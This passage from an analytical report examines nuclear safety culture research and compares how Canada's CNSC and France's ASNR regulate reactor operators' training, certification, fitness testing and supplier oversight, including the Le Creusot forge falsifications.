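Research in other industries gives similar figures. Three reviews published between 2006 and 2010 found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between survey scores and accidents or injuries. The reviews differ somewhat on the direction of the effect. In the psychologist Sharon Clarke's review, the correlation was stronger in six studies that recorded accidents after the survey (−0.35) than in 25 that used earlier accidents (−0.22), which suggests that the scores have some predictive value. But Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later scores better than scores predicted later injuries. Both effects probably exist. In a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin, good scores led to more motivation and safer behaviour, and safer behaviour led to fewer accidents the next year, but the scores didn't predict accidents directly.

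Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cited the American nuclear study and two of the reviews as evidence that safety performance improves when safety culture does. The nuclear study doesn't establish this, because it compared different plants and didn't follow any plant while its culture improved.

A good score can also be badly misleading in a single case. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) describes research by Stian Antonsen on an offshore platform with rather good questionnaire results. Within weeks or months, the platform came close to a catastrophe, and the inquiry described its culture very differently. One case doesn't disprove a correlation, but a correlation of this size is of little help to a regulator, who has to judge one plant at a time. There is also no accepted score below which a culture counts as unhealthy.

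### Vagueness, blame and power

Critics object first that the concept of safety culture is too vague. Under the IAEA's 1991 definition, safety issues must receive the attention "warranted by their significance". The anthropologist Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants, argued that deciding what is significant is the hard part. At Davis-Besse, everyone could have agreed with the definition and still disagreed about how significant the rust on the reactor head was. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) add that researchers lose analytical rigour when they narrow culture down to safety, and should return to what sociologists and anthropologists mean by "culture".

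The sociologist Andrew Hopkins would drop the term "safety culture". As Le Coze explains, Hopkins thinks the term confuses people and that it is more useful to ask how an organization's culture as a whole influences safety. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who has developed safety programmes for industry, takes nearly the opposite view, that fine theoretical distinctions are too fragile to build a working system on. Hudson has a point about inspections, because an inspector doesn't need a theory of culture to find out whether anyone answered a technician's report. But vagueness does matter when a company sums up its whole culture in one number.

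A more serious objection, which Silbey (2009) makes in *Taming Prometheus*, is that talk of safety culture often makes the lowest-level workers responsible for safety, although they have the least authority. One of her examples is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP cited worker fatigue as one of the root causes, but an independent panel pointed out that the fatigue came from management's policy of relying on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. BP had also judged safety largely by individual injury rates, which were improving, and so believed the larger risks were under control. The American nuclear study gives some support to the panel's view of injury rates, since worker injuries were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year.

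However, the panel itself used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, and it held the corporate board responsible. The concept can evidently be used to blame leaders as well as workers, and the IAEA's framework focuses mostly on leaders. Its leader responsibility trait has eight attributes, more than any other trait, compared with three for individual responsibility. The eight cover resources, rewards and promotions. Miller and colleagues also recommend that efforts to change a safety culture start with managers' behaviour and decisions.

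The framework deals less well with Silbey's point about power. She argues that people low in the hierarchy often have vital information but can't persuade their superiors to believe it, and that writing on safety culture hardly mentions power or conflicting interests. Managers who assume that everyone wants the same thing will tend to see a dispute over overtime as a failure of communication. Silbey suggests that competing centers of power can make dangerous technologies safer, and regards the decline of trade unions as a loss for safety. The IAEA's framework encourages differing opinions and fair ways to resolve conflicts, but none of its 43 attributes mentions unions or gives staff a way to overrule a manager who hears their concerns and decides to carry on.

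According to Le Coze, Antonsen would keep the concept of safety culture but study power and subcultures along with it. Assessors taking this approach would report control room staff's answers separately from executives' instead of averaging them, and would ask who won the last few arguments about money.

Companies can also manipulate these assessments. A plant manager who knows the ten traits can have posters printed, coach staff before the interviews and encourage the most loyal people to join the focus groups. Questionnaires are particularly easy to influence because the favourable answer is usually obvious. Managers have more reason to influence the result if the score affects their bonuses or the regulator's opinion of the plant, so a regulator that set a minimum score would probably make the scores less accurate. The regulator would do better to inspect a plant more closely when its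 score is low or when managers' and technicians' scores differ widely, and to give a high score little weight unless the repair records support it.

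## How Canada applies the standards

Three companies run Canada's nuclear power plants: Ontario Power Generation (OPG) and Bruce Power in Ontario, and NB Power in New Brunswick. One regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), licenses all three and decides who may operate the reactor controls, so in Canada one can trace an international recommendation to a duty on an individual.

### The company has to be qualified

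Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997) prohibits anyone from running a nuclear facility without a licence. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission may issue or renew a licence only if it considers the applicant "qualified" to do the licensed work and expects it to make adequate provision for safety, the environment and national security. The Act doesn't define "qualified", so the Commission can ask about managers and staff as well as equipment. It normally has to hold a public hearing before it decides, where critics may challenge the applicant's record.

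The Act is only loosely connected to the IAEA's standards. Its preamble calls for consistent national and international standards, and one of the Commission's tasks is to achieve conformity with the international obligations Canada has accepted. Those obligations include the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has general articles on staffing and priority to safety, but they don't include GSR Part 2. The Commission can therefore use the IAEA's requirements to judge whether a company is qualified, but it doesn't have to.

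The Government of Canada's *Class I Nuclear Facilities Regulations* (2000), which cover reactors, are more specific about what a company has to put in its application:

- For almost any licence, it has to describe its management system, including measures to promote and support safety culture, and its programme for human performance, including measures to ensure that workers are fit for duty.
- For a licence to build, it adds a programme and schedule for recruiting, training and qualifying staff, and a description of any full-scope simulator it proposes.
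- For a licence to operate, it adds the responsibilities of workers, the qualifications they need, how it will train and requalify them, and the results of the recruitment and training so far.

The demand for results is the most useful of these, because a company can't open a plant if its training programme exists only on paper. The wording on safety culture and human performance dates from 2017, the year after the IAEA published GSR Part 2.

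### How a regulatory document becomes binding

These regulations would still let a company propose a fairly poor training programme. The CNSC sets the standard in regulatory documents, or REGDOCs, which use the same vocabulary as the IAEA. According to *REGDOC-3.5.3, Regulatory Fundamentals, Version 3* (2023), "shall" and "must" express requirements and "should" expresses guidance.

A REGDOC isn't a regulation, though, and it binds a company only through the licence. Justice LeBlanc (2024) explained how in *Power Workers' Union v. Canada (Attorney General)*, a Federal Court of Appeal judgment. The Act lets the Commission attach any licence condition it considers necessary. Each company has a "licensing basis", which limits what it may do, and the REGDOCs cited in that basis form part of the licence. Mandatory conditions then bind the company. They also bind its workers where they are meant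 to protect people or the environment, because a separate regulation requires workers to follow their employer's measures for that purpose.

Breaking a licence condition is an offence punishable by a fine of up to C$1 million, up to five years in prison, or both. Anyone who shows that they exercised all due diligence has a defence. The Act also makes it an offence to discipline a person for giving information to an inspector, whereas the IAEA's leadership guide only recommends that managers protect staff from retaliation. But the Canadian offence doesn't protect people who complain only to their own managers.

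The CNSC can change its requirements without waiting for Parliament, but publishing a new document doesn't immediately change anyone's duties. In June 2023, CNSC staff asked the Commission to approve the second version of its rules on certifying reactor staff, and the CNSC published them in October. The three power companies then applied to amend their operating licences to implement the new version, according to the CNSC's *Reference Package for CMD 24-H110*.

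### What the documents ask for

Five sets of rules cover most of what the IAEA recommends on managers and staff. N286 comes from CSA Group, a Canadian standards body.

| Document | What a power plant has to do | How it compares with the IAEA's texts |
|---|---|---|
| REGDOC-2.1.1 and CSA N286 | Run a management system that treats safety as the paramount consideration | N286 dates from 2012, before GSR Part 2, but has more detail on matters such as purchasing and commissioning |
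| REGDOC-2.1.2 | Commit in writing to fostering a safety culture, and assess it at least every five years | GSR Part 2 says only "regularly" |
| REGDOC-2.2.2 | Use a systematic approach to train workers whose mistakes could cause harm | SSR-2/2 has a similar rule for power plants, while the Canadian one also covers other facilities, such as uranium mines |
| REGDOC-2.2.3 | Fill certain posts only with people whom the CNSC has certified | SSG-75 recommends authorization but lets each country decide who grants it |
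| REGDOC-2.2.4, Volume II | Test workers in safety-critical posts for alcohol and drugs, including at random | SSG-75 recommends a programme to detect abuse but doesn't specify random tests |

REGDOC-2.1.1 mainly explains management systems, and the detailed requirements are in CSA standard N286. People from the nuclear companies sit on the CSA committees alongside CNSC staff. This makes the rules more likely to work in practice, but it also gives the companies a say in how strict the rules are.

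The age of N286 matters more, because the 2012 edition predates the leadership duties in GSR Part 2. A Canadian plant could therefore have a very good management system under N286 without anybody having checked whether its managers lead. REGDOC-2.1.2 fills part of the gap, because its safety culture assessments cover managers' behaviour, but five years is a long interval between them. At Davis-Besse, less than two years passed between the restart with acid on the reactor head and the discovery of the hole in it.

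The training rules, REGDOC-2.2.2, have a similar history. The current version dates from 2016, six years before SSG-75, so any IAEA advice it draws on comes from the 2002 guide or older reports. This probably does little harm, because the five phases of systematic training have hardly changed.

The IAEA's influence is easiest to document for the rules on drugs and alcohol. According to the Federal Court, whose ruling LeBlanc reviewed, the Commission was responding partly to IAEA guidance after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Other reasons were changing practice abroad, research on the tests' accuracy, and Canada's legalization of cannabis in 2018. IAEA recommendations probably usually enter national law this way, as one influence among several.

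### One operator's certificate

In the invented example above, Novak, the applicant from the coal-fired plants, was six months short of the nuclear experience that SSG-75 suggests for a control room operator. Suppose he now has that experience and his plant is in Ontario.

Under the regulations, the employer has to apply to the CNSC on the candidate's behalf. It must state that the candidate meets the qualification requirements in the licence, has passed the training programme and the examination, and is, in the employer's opinion, capable of doing the job. Because of the last requirement, the employer can hold back someone who passes every test but panics easily or cuts corners.

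The prerequisites are in the CNSC's *REGDOC-2.2.3, Personnel Certification, Volume III* (2023), which sets detailed requirements for reactor staff. These staff include control room operators, shift supervisors and the senior health physicist, who is responsible for radiation protection. Novak's degree helps, but he still has to learn the science behind the reactor and the station's systems, and use the simulator to learn how to handle faults. He also works in the control room under the supervision of a certified operator. The programme typically takes around three years, even for somebody who already knows the plant.

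The CNSC used to set the examinations, and the regulations still provide for this where a licence requires it. The companies now run the examinations under the CNSC's rules. The 2019 version of the certification document already made them responsible for the programmes that train and examine candidates. Novak's employer therefore trains him, tests him and vouches for him. In the United States, operators take an operating test that the regulator runs.

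A designated officer, an official the Commission has authorized to certify people, usually makes the decision. Once the application arrives, the officer *may* certify Novak but doesn't have to, even if the file is complete. But the officer has probably never seen him work, and most of the evidence comes from a company that needs operators. The value of CNSC certification therefore depends on how often its staff check the examinations themselves. If they do this well, certification has an advantage over company authorization alone, because both the employer and the regulator must agree before anyone takes the controls.

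If the officer intends to refuse, Novak and the company must get at least 30 days' notice, with reasons. Either can then ask to be heard, in person or in writing, and must receive a decision with reasons. The Act lists appeals against designated officers' decisions on licences and orders, but not on certificates. The Commission can reopen an officer's decision on its own initiative. If it doesn't, Novak would presumably have to go to the Federal Court.

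A certificate lasts five years. Before 2000, it stayed valid for as long as the holder worked at the facility. To renew Novak's certificate, the company has to state that he has done the job safely and competently, kept up his training and passed the requalification tests, and that he is still capable. Five years is longer than the two to three years that the IAEA describes as typical for reviews by companies. But the renewal criteria include how he has behaved at work, which is not among the four criteria that SSG-75 lists for authorization.

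Taking a certificate away requires the same 30 days' notice and chance to be heard. This procedure protects Novak's career, but it would be far too slow if an inspector found him asleep at the panel. In such a case, the company can take him off shift at once, and an inspector can order the company to take any measure needed for safety.

### Having enough certified people

A plant needs enough certificate holders to fill every shift. Under the Act, anyone in charge of a nuclear facility commits an offence if they fail to ensure that the staff the licence requires are present at all times, even during a legal strike. A worker who walks off the job without following the procedure in the licence also commits an offence.

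Suppose a station with four reactors needs one certified operator for each reactor around the clock. It needs at least 20 operators for five crews, or 24 for six. With 22, it could run five crews with only two people to spare. If several operators retired together, training replacements from scratch would take about three years, and the company would have to borrow people from other crews or pay for overtime until then. A regulator should therefore count the people in training as well as those who are certified.

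CNSC staff review the plants' safety performance in public every year. The latest *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2024* is dated 25 September 2025. Staff added a supplement for the Commission's meeting in late March 2026, nearly 15 months after the end of 2024. Inspectors can ask a plant for its staffing figures at any time, but outsiders who rely on these reports may learn of a shortage long after it began.

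### Random drug tests and the limits of fitness rules

Rules on fitness can intrude more on workers' private lives than rules on training, and Canadian unions have gone to court over how far the CNSC's rules may go. REGDOC-2.2.4 requires companies to test people in safety-critical posts for alcohol and drugs before they start in the post, when there are reasonable grounds, after an incident, when they return to duty after a problem, and at random. People in these posts make up less than 10 percent of the workforce at high-security sites.

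The number of random tests each year must equal at least 25 percent of the number of workers covered. Every worker has the same chance of selection each time, including those just tested. At the minimum rate, a worker has about a 22 percent chance of being tested at least once in a year, and about a 71 percent chance over the five years of a certificate.

Six workers and their unions challenged only the random tests and the tests before placement. They relied mainly on section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. In January 2022 the Federal Court granted an injunction that stopped these tests while the case went on. It ruled against the workers and unions in June 2023, and the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed their appeal in November 2024.

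Everyone agreed that taking breath, saliva or urine is a seizure. The dispute was over whether this seizure was reasonable, and the unions made three main arguments.

They pointed out that nobody had shown an impairment problem at Canadian nuclear sites. LeBlanc accepted this but found evidence of gaps in how companies detected impairment, which they did partly by having supervisors watch for odd behaviour. The court also reasoned that the Commission didn't have to wait for a nuclear accident, because even one might be too many. This is a fair argument for reactors, but it is also a powerful one, because a regulator of any dangerous industry could make it. The court limited it by stressing that a nuclear accident could do greater and longer-lasting damage than one on a railway or at a chemical plant.

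The unions also argued that people have a strong privacy interest in their own bodies. The court replied that these workers have a reduced expectation of privacy, because they hold critical jobs in a highly regulated industry and the samples are among the least intrusive to take. It compared the workers with drivers, whom police in British Columbia can stop for a roadside breath test.

Finally, the unions argued that the Commission had used the wrong legal instrument. The Act allows it to make regulations on medical tests, with the government's approval, and the unions thought only such a regulation could authorize these seizures. The court held that the general power to attach licence conditions was enough, even though that part of the Act doesn't mention drug tests.

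OPG had raised similar doubts in its comments on the proposal. It asked for a clearer basis in legislation, to allow a proper public debate and reduce the risk of delay from lawsuits. It wanted any random testing to cover only certified staff and certain security officers, and it objected that a drug test can detect past use without showing that a worker is impaired. OPG later defended the rules in court, but its warning about delay was correct. The Commission spent about a decade on consultation, and the injunctions then held up the disputed tests for years.

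The unions asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case, and it refused on 29 May 2025, with costs (docket, *Power Workers’ Union, et al. v. Attorney General of Canada, et al*, 2025). A refusal doesn't mean that the Court agrees with the reasoning, but it leaves the appeal ruling in force and the unions with no further appeal.

Other Canadian employers can't simply copy the rule. In July 2026 an arbitrator found that random drug testing at the Toronto Transit Commission, which runs the city's buses and subway, violated the Charter (Wilson, 2026, *Random drug testing at TTC violates Charter*). The agency dropped random drug and alcohol tests soon afterwards (Wilson, 2026, *TTC officially scraps random drug, alcohol testing for workers*). Drunk bus drivers can also kill people, but LeBlanc had distinguished tests that an employer imposes on its own authority from tests that a regulator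 makes a condition of a licence. Arbitrators have generally rejected employers' own rules requiring random tests for everyone in a dangerous workplace, unless there was a reason such as a general problem with drugs or alcohol.

An intrusive fitness rule therefore seems to have a much better chance in Canada if it comes from a regulator with a clear safety mandate and covers only the few people whose mistakes could be disastrous.

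### Chief executives and directors

A control room operator needs a certificate, must pass tests to renew it and may have to give a urine sample without warning. The CNSC does not certify chief executives or directors, and the person who sets the operator's budget does not have to meet any of these requirements.

Part of the legal reason is the wording of the Act, which lets the Commission certify people who work in a nuclear facility or another place that handles nuclear material. A plant manager clearly fits that description, so the Commission could require a certificate for that post. A chief executive at a head office in Toronto fits less well, and an outside director who attends a few meetings a year hardly fits at all.

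The Commission has two other ways to influence who leads a company. It could decide that a company with incompetent leaders isn't "qualified" and refuse to renew its licence. This is a strong threat but hard to use, because Ontario gets about half of its electricity from nuclear plants and no regulator would lightly close one over a bad appointment. Or the Commission could attach a licence condition, for example that the chief executive must have some nuclear experience or complete a course. The drug-testing judgment makes this easier to defend, since the court read the power to set conditions broadly and didn't think a more specific power elsewhere in the Act limited it. A court might still ask how closely a director's qualifications affect safety, and that link is harder to show than it is for a drunk operator.

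If a company commits a violation, any director or officer who directed, authorized, agreed to, acquiesced in or took part in it can also face a penalty, even if the CNSC takes no action against the company. "Acquiesced" could cover a director who read that the plant was breaking a licence condition and kept quiet. Due diligence is no defence against these penalties, although it is a defence against prosecution.

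However, the penalties are small. The maximum is C$25,000 for an individual and C$100,000 for a company, though each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A 900-megawatt reactor selling power at C$80 per megawatt-hour earns C$25,000 in about 20 minutes. The Commission may also publish the names of those who committed a violation, which is probably more serious for a well-paid executive than the penalty.

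## How France applies the standards

Électricité de France (EDF), which the state has wholly owned since 2023, runs all 57 of France's power reactors and decides who may operate them. The state does not certify even control room operators. Instead, the regulator examines the company by reviewing its training and records and observing its crews at work.

### A regulator that absorbed its own experts

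Until the end of 2024, two public bodies shared oversight of nuclear safety. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) inspected plants and made the decisions, while the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and assessed technical questions. On 1 January 2025 they merged into a single authority, the ASNR. About 1,600 staff came from IRSN and 500 from ASN, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The ASNR has 325 inspectors and had a budget of €380 million in 2025, according to *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (Durliat, 2025), a presentation by the head of its Lyon division.

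The institute's staff included specialists in human and organizational factors, meaning everything in a work situation or an organization that affects how people do their jobs. ASN could ask them, for example, whether EDF could safely reorganize its shift teams, and it was free to reject their opinion. The specialists and the decision makers now have the same employer.

The merger should make it easier for a specialist to join an inspection at short notice. In its report on 2025, ASNR says it plans to give more weight to the practical factors that affect safety, in both expert assessments and inspections. But the merger also makes disagreements harder to see from outside. Outsiders can repeat the calculation for a cracked pipe, but a finding that a crew is overstretched depends much more on judgement. A manager who wants to approve a restart quickly can therefore tone it down more easily.

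Parliament saw the problem and asked for internal rules on how to separate expert assessment from decision-making. According to ASNR, its commissioners adopted them on 21 January 2025, along with charters on ethics and outside expertise. In a scholarly article, Lorino still questions how the merger will affect the openness to the public that French nuclear safety had developed over 20 years. An earlier Assemblée nationale report had called the old system well organized and effective, despite some administrative complexity. The government justified the merger largely by the need for speed, because France plans to build new reactors.

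### From the Environment Code to the technician

Under Article L. 593-7 of the Environment Code, the French state considers an operator's technical and financial capacity when it decides whether to authorize a new nuclear installation. Canada similarly requires a licensee to be "qualified", but its operating licences expire, and the company then has to show again that it is qualified. The French test comes up less often because an authorization has no end date, though the operator must review the safety of each reactor every ten years.

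The detailed duties are in the ministerial Order of 7 February 2012, which applies to a nuclear installation from design until the state releases it from control. The table compares the order's main articles on people and management with the IAEA's texts.

| Article of the Order | What EDF has to do | Closest IAEA text |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Keep enough technical competence in-house to understand the basis of its own activities | GSR Part 2, paragraph 4.24 |
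| 2.2.2 | Monitor outside contractors and suppliers, using people competent to do so | GSR Part 2, Requirement 11 |
| 2.3.1 | Adopt a policy that gives priority to protecting people and the environment, above all by preventing accidents | SSG-72 on safety policy |
| 2.4.1 | Run an integrated management system, so that safety counts in every decision about the plant | GSR Part 2, Requirements 3 and 6 |
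| 2.5.5 | Have competent and qualified people carry out activities important to protection, and train them | SSR-2/2 on qualification and training |

An "activity important to protection" is one that the safety case depends on, such as testing an emergency diesel generator. The technician who runs the test must be competent, and a different person must check the work. If both come from a contractor, EDF has to make sure the contractor trains them.

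ASN also wrote guides, including Guide 30 on safety policy and management systems. Like the IAEA's guides, they are non-binding recommendations. The ASNR can issue decisions that impose binding requirements on all operators or on a single plant. EDF writes the operating rules that its crews follow, but needs the ASNR's authorization for important changes and must declare smaller ones.

Over the years these rules have become a burden on operators. ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d’EDF* (2026), a chapter of its latest annual report, acknowledges a frequent complaint that the complexity of the operating rules can make operators lose sight of the point of their work and can harm safety. Each new accident scenario tends to require extra equipment, which then needs extra rules. EDF has started to simplify the rules and plans to rewrite them completely in the long term.

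### What came from the IAEA and what came through Europe

The IAEA's ideas reached French law mostly through the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which adopted a directive on nuclear safety in 2009 and strengthened it in 2014. Unlike the IAEA's GSR Part 2, the directive can be enforced against countries in court. Euratom's members, the EU countries, must write its provisions into national law, and the European Commission can take a country that doesn't to the EU's Court of Justice.

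The directive gives the licence holder primary responsibility for safety, which it can't delegate, and requires it to have enough qualified staff. The 2014 amendment extended the staffing requirement to contractors and subcontractors. It also requires management systems that encourage staff at all levels to question how well safety practices work and to report problems promptly. France changed its Environment Code in 2016 to match. Most of these requirements resemble the IAEA's standards, but a court can enforce them.

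The national regulators that make up the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) drew up a list of "reference levels", based largely on IAEA standards, and committed to bringing their national rules up to them. The reference levels have no legal force of their own, but they are specific. For example, one requires staff who control changes in a plant's operating state to hold an authorization that is valid for a set period, and the licensee must have procedures for granting it. A country can therefore meet this level without a state examination.

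The officials who drafted the 2012 Order drew on WENRA's work, European law and the experience of French inspectors. The IAEA's direct influence is clearest in the integrated management system, the central idea of its 2006 requirements. GSR Part 2 came four years after the Order, which probably explains why the Order has a good deal on policies, systems and suppliers but no equivalent of the IAEA's duty on managers to show leadership. The Canadian standard N286 also dates from 2012 and has the same gap.

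### How EDF authorizes an operator

Suppose Morel has worked for several years as a field operator at an EDF plant and wants to move to the control room. EDF selects him and sends him on its initial course for operators. EDF's training unit teaches the theory and runs the simulator sessions. He also does parts of the job under supervision during placements at the plant.

At the end of this process, the candidate's managers at EDF decide whether to authorize him, using his course results, his assessments and what they have seen of his work. They can limit or withdraw the authorization later. No government official examines him, and the ASNR doesn't sign the authorization. If EDF refuses him, his dispute is with his employer. In Canada, the regulator can refuse a candidate, who then has a right to written reasons and a hearing.

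This system depends on the plants to provide practical placements, which are not always completed. After inspecting the training unit, ASN described the 2019 completion rate for placements as unsatisfactory, with field staff the most affected, in a letter that appears to date from 2021. The inspectors wanted the training unit to remind the plants of the course requirements, but a training unit can't easily force a plant manager to release people or find them a supervisor. A plant that is short of operators has a motive to shorten the placements, and it also decides whether the trainee is ready.

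If Morel later becomes a shift manager, safety engineers from outside the operating crews will also check the reactors' safety. Every EDF plant has these engineers, and they make their own check each day, far more often than a certificate is renewed. When a safety engineer disagrees with the shift manager about whether a reactor may keep running, the plant's management has to deal with the disagreement.

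### What the inspectors check instead

Durliat (2025), in *Le contrôle des installations nucléaires*, counts 36 inspections of Tricastin, a four-reactor plant, presumably in a single year. Some of these inspections concern people rather than pipes and pumps. ASNR's inspectors also enforce labour law at nuclear plants, so they can check operators' working hours as well as assess the safety risks of fatigue.

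In 2025 the ASNR began a two-year series of inspections on how crews control the nuclear reaction. Inspectors visited nine plants, looked at training, interviewed the staff involved at length and had them work through situations in the control room. They found that practices had improved, but some plants were late in carrying out EDF's measures. At a few, the daily schedule didn't properly identify the activities that could disturb the reaction.

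The inspectors also test whole crews. In March 2025, about ten of them went to the new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, with an accident scenario that they hadn't shown EDF. The crew handled it well on a full-scale simulator, but staff communicated less well, making mistakes when they read and copied figures that the emergency team needed. An unannounced exercise at the same plant in August went much worse. According to WISE International (2025), an anti-nuclear group, the ASNR wrote that the plant's emergency organization seemed "insufficient" and that training could be improved. Staff couldn't find some of the emergency equipment for the inspectors. EDF replied that the findings didn't call its emergency resources into question.

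The difference between the two exercises suggests that a good result on a simulator is weak evidence of how well the rest of a plant's emergency organization would perform. It also supports unannounced tests, since a plant with advance notice can put its best people on shift.

The annual report is fairly positive about skills in general. Since a series of inspections in 2023, EDF has made managers pay more attention to them, and in 2025 it extended to all its plants a software tool that tracks skills, including rare ones. It has also put small simulators close to the control rooms so crews can rehearse a delicate operation shortly before they do it.

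But ASNR finds too few experienced people to tutor newcomers. It also finds more self-study, which doesn't combine theory with practice. The two problems are probably linked, because a plant that lacks tutors will be tempted to give people a computer course instead, and its training records will still look complete.

EDF reported 784 significant safety events in 2025. The ASNR also judged that EDF usually analyses technical faults and human errors correctly but doesn't look hard enough at causes in the organization or in people's working conditions. At some plants, human factors specialists help from the start of an investigation, while at others they only read the finished analysis. If an investigation finds only that the operator chose the wrong valve, it tends to lead to more training for the operator, even if the real problem was that three people had asked for something else at the same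 moment.

The ASNR pressed EDF on this at Cattenom, a plant near the Luxembourg border. ASNR's *Campagne d'arrêts 2025* (2025) lists 13 significant safety events there in a single maintenance shutdown. The regulator demanded an analysis of the events as a whole, rather than one by one, and ASNR's *Bilan 2025* (2026) says it wanted a focus on organizational and human aspects. EDF's *Analyse de sûreté de la campagne d'arrêts 2025* points to two very busy years, with 25,000 maintenance tasks in one shutdown and 28,000 in another. EDF also argues that the number of reports shows how good the plant is at detecting anomalies. That argument has some merit, because French plants report even events that rate zero on the international scale. But two of the 13 events rated higher than zero, and a plant that detects its mistakes well may still be making too many.

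### The inspector general

EDF has its own safety inspectors at three levels. Safety engineers work at the plants, and an audit unit covers the whole nuclear production division. The inspector general for nuclear safety and radiation protection is at the top and reports to the chairman of the group.

In the report on 2024, ASN praised the competence and independence of the internal inspectors but found that some plants had been short of safety engineers for long periods. A year later, ASNR saw gradual improvement, though some plants were still below their targets. The shortage matters more in France than in countries where the regulator examines operators, because EDF's internal check has to cover some of what the regulator's examination would.

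The inspector general in recent years has been Jean Casabianca, a retired admiral. He addresses his annual report to the chairman, but EDF publishes it in French and English. EDF's *Rapport de l'Inspecteur Général pour la Sûreté Nucléaire et la Radioprotection 2022* (2023) deliberately stresses what still needs to improve. In the previous year's report, *Rapport IGSNR 2021*, Casabianca (2022) described operational safety as mixed and devoted a chapter to skills, responsibility and supervision on the ground.

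A more recent warning concerns wind and solar power. When the wind picks up, reactors have to reduce their output and raise it again later. According to AASSDN's *Un rapport explosif d'EDF amorce la fin des éoliennes*, an article hostile to wind power, the inspector general's report of early 2025 set out the technical and economic risks of adding large amounts of wind and solar power to the grid. A nuclear company could be biased against its competitors, but the ASNR has also found a related problem in the control rooms. The grid operator may ask for many changes of power in one shift, and crews then have to replan tests and maintenance that need a stable reactor. The ASNR thinks this can reduce their alertness and suggests that EDF study the effects.

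This arrangement goes further than SSG-72, which recommends only that independent overseers report to senior management. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of a chief executive who ignores safety, because EDF's chairman is also its chief executive. Publishing the report helps more, because directors, unions and journalists can all read it, so the chairman can't easily hide a critical one.

### The forge at Le Creusot

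The hardest test of EDF's duty to monitor its suppliers was at Le Creusot, a steel town in Burgundy, where a forge made very large reactor parts such as vessel heads and sections of steam generators. Areva, the state-controlled reactor builder, bought the forge in 2006. ASN had alerted EDF to serious quality problems there as early as 2005, according to *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*, a critical article by Laponche and Labrousse (2026).

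In late 2014, tests on steel like that in Flamanville's new reactor vessel found too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. ASN asked Areva to review the forge's past work, found the review inadequate, and asked it to look further back. In spring 2016, Areva reported irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files, some from the 1960s. About 50 of them concerned parts in French reactors. Staff had altered or left out measurements. The forge had also marked some files with two bars and kept information in them that it didn't show customers or the regulator.

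One of these parts was in a steam generator at Fessenheim, in Alsace. The forge hadn't cut enough off the end of the steel ingot, where impurities collect, and the documents concealed this. ASN suspended the steam generator's certificate in July 2016. The reactor restarted in April 2018, after tests and calculations had satisfied ASN that the steel was strong enough. Most of the other irregularities turned out not to threaten safety either, but nobody could have known that from the files.

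Nearly everyone with a duty to check had missed it: the forge's own quality control, Areva, EDF, the outside inspection bodies and ASN. They had mostly checked documents, which were false. EDF can't blame a gap in the law, because an order of 1984 already required operators to supervise the quality of their suppliers' work. The 2012 Order made that duty more detailed.

Competence alone might not have been enough for an informed customer in the IAEA's sense to detect the fraud, because a well-forged certificate looks genuine even to an expert. But an expert who had heard of quality problems in 2005 could have sent a sample of the steel to another laboratory or visited the forge unannounced. If Laponche and Labrousse are right about the warning, EDF had good reason to do both. The Order requires monitoring in proportion to what is at stake, and few parts matter more than a reactor vessel, whose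 failure the safety case rules out.

Afterwards, ASN required EDF to have the records of the forge's parts reviewed for every reactor. It also adapted its inspections to look for fraud, and in 2018 it opened a channel for whistleblowers. Prosecutors began an investigation. At the end of 2017 EDF took control of Areva's reactor business, now called Framatome, which included the forge. EDF's engineers can presumably see the forge's internal files more easily now. But EDF also loses money if its subsidiary has to scrap a part, so its monitors need to be as suspicious of Framatome as they would be of an outside supplier. The IAEA's definition of a supplier is broad enough to include a subsidiary.

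The vessel head at Flamanville has the carbon problem, not a falsified file, but it went into service on condition that EDF replace it. The new head reached the site in June 2026, and EDF scheduled the replacement for a 350-day shutdown starting in September.

Suppliers have improved since then, but ASNR (2026) found again in 2025 that some subcontractors hadn't absorbed the quality standards and technical requirements of nuclear work, partly because nobody had properly explained to them what was at stake. EDF also gives too little weight to this understanding when it approves suppliers. A company that doesn't know why a requirement exists is more likely to think a small deviation is harmless, which may be how some of the trouble at Le Creusot started.

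The same question applies to contractors inside the plants. Reuters' *French nuclear safety at risk from outsourcing* (2018) covers a parliamentary report from that year calling EDF's reliance on outsourcing excessive. Since 2016 the law has generally allowed no more than two tiers of subcontractors for important work, and the operator may not outsource the running of the reactor. EDF is now trying to bring core skills back in-house, but the ASNR finds that the plants are doing this very unevenly. The Court of Auditors, which audits public bodies, also wants EDF to clarify its strategy, according to Batinfo's *Report of the Court of Auditors*. The workforce to rebuild is large, since maintenance of the 56 older reactors costs more than €6 billion a year.

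### France and Canada compared

The French choice has the same advantage for accountability as the British one, because EDF can't cite a state certificate in its defense after an accident. In Canada the employer also has to vouch for each candidate, so it is still responsible, but it can share the blame. The Canadian system looks better for the operators themselves, because a plant manager can't take away their certificates, whereas Morel gets his authorization from the same managers who may be pressing him to hurry.

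The workload of certifying operators is a weaker argument for the French system than it seems. Suppose each of EDF's 57 reactors needs two control room operators around the clock and the plants have six crews. That makes 684 operators, or about 137 renewals a year if certificates last five years, as they do in Canada. An authority with 325 inspectors could probably manage this, especially if EDF ran the examinations. The larger problem is that reading candidates' files would leave inspectors less time to watch crews at work, which is how they find out about missing tutors and unfinished placements.

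Neither France's nor Canada's oversight is clearly more independent. The French state owns EDF, and the president appoints EDF's chairman and three of the ASNR's five commissioners, including its head. The commissioners serve a single six-year term, which protects them, but the same government wants both cheap electricity and a strict regulator. In Canada, Ontario owns OPG and New Brunswick owns NB Power, while the regulator is federal, so the government that would lose money from a shutdown isn't the one that appoints the regulator. However, the Canadian companies run the examinations that the certificates depend on.

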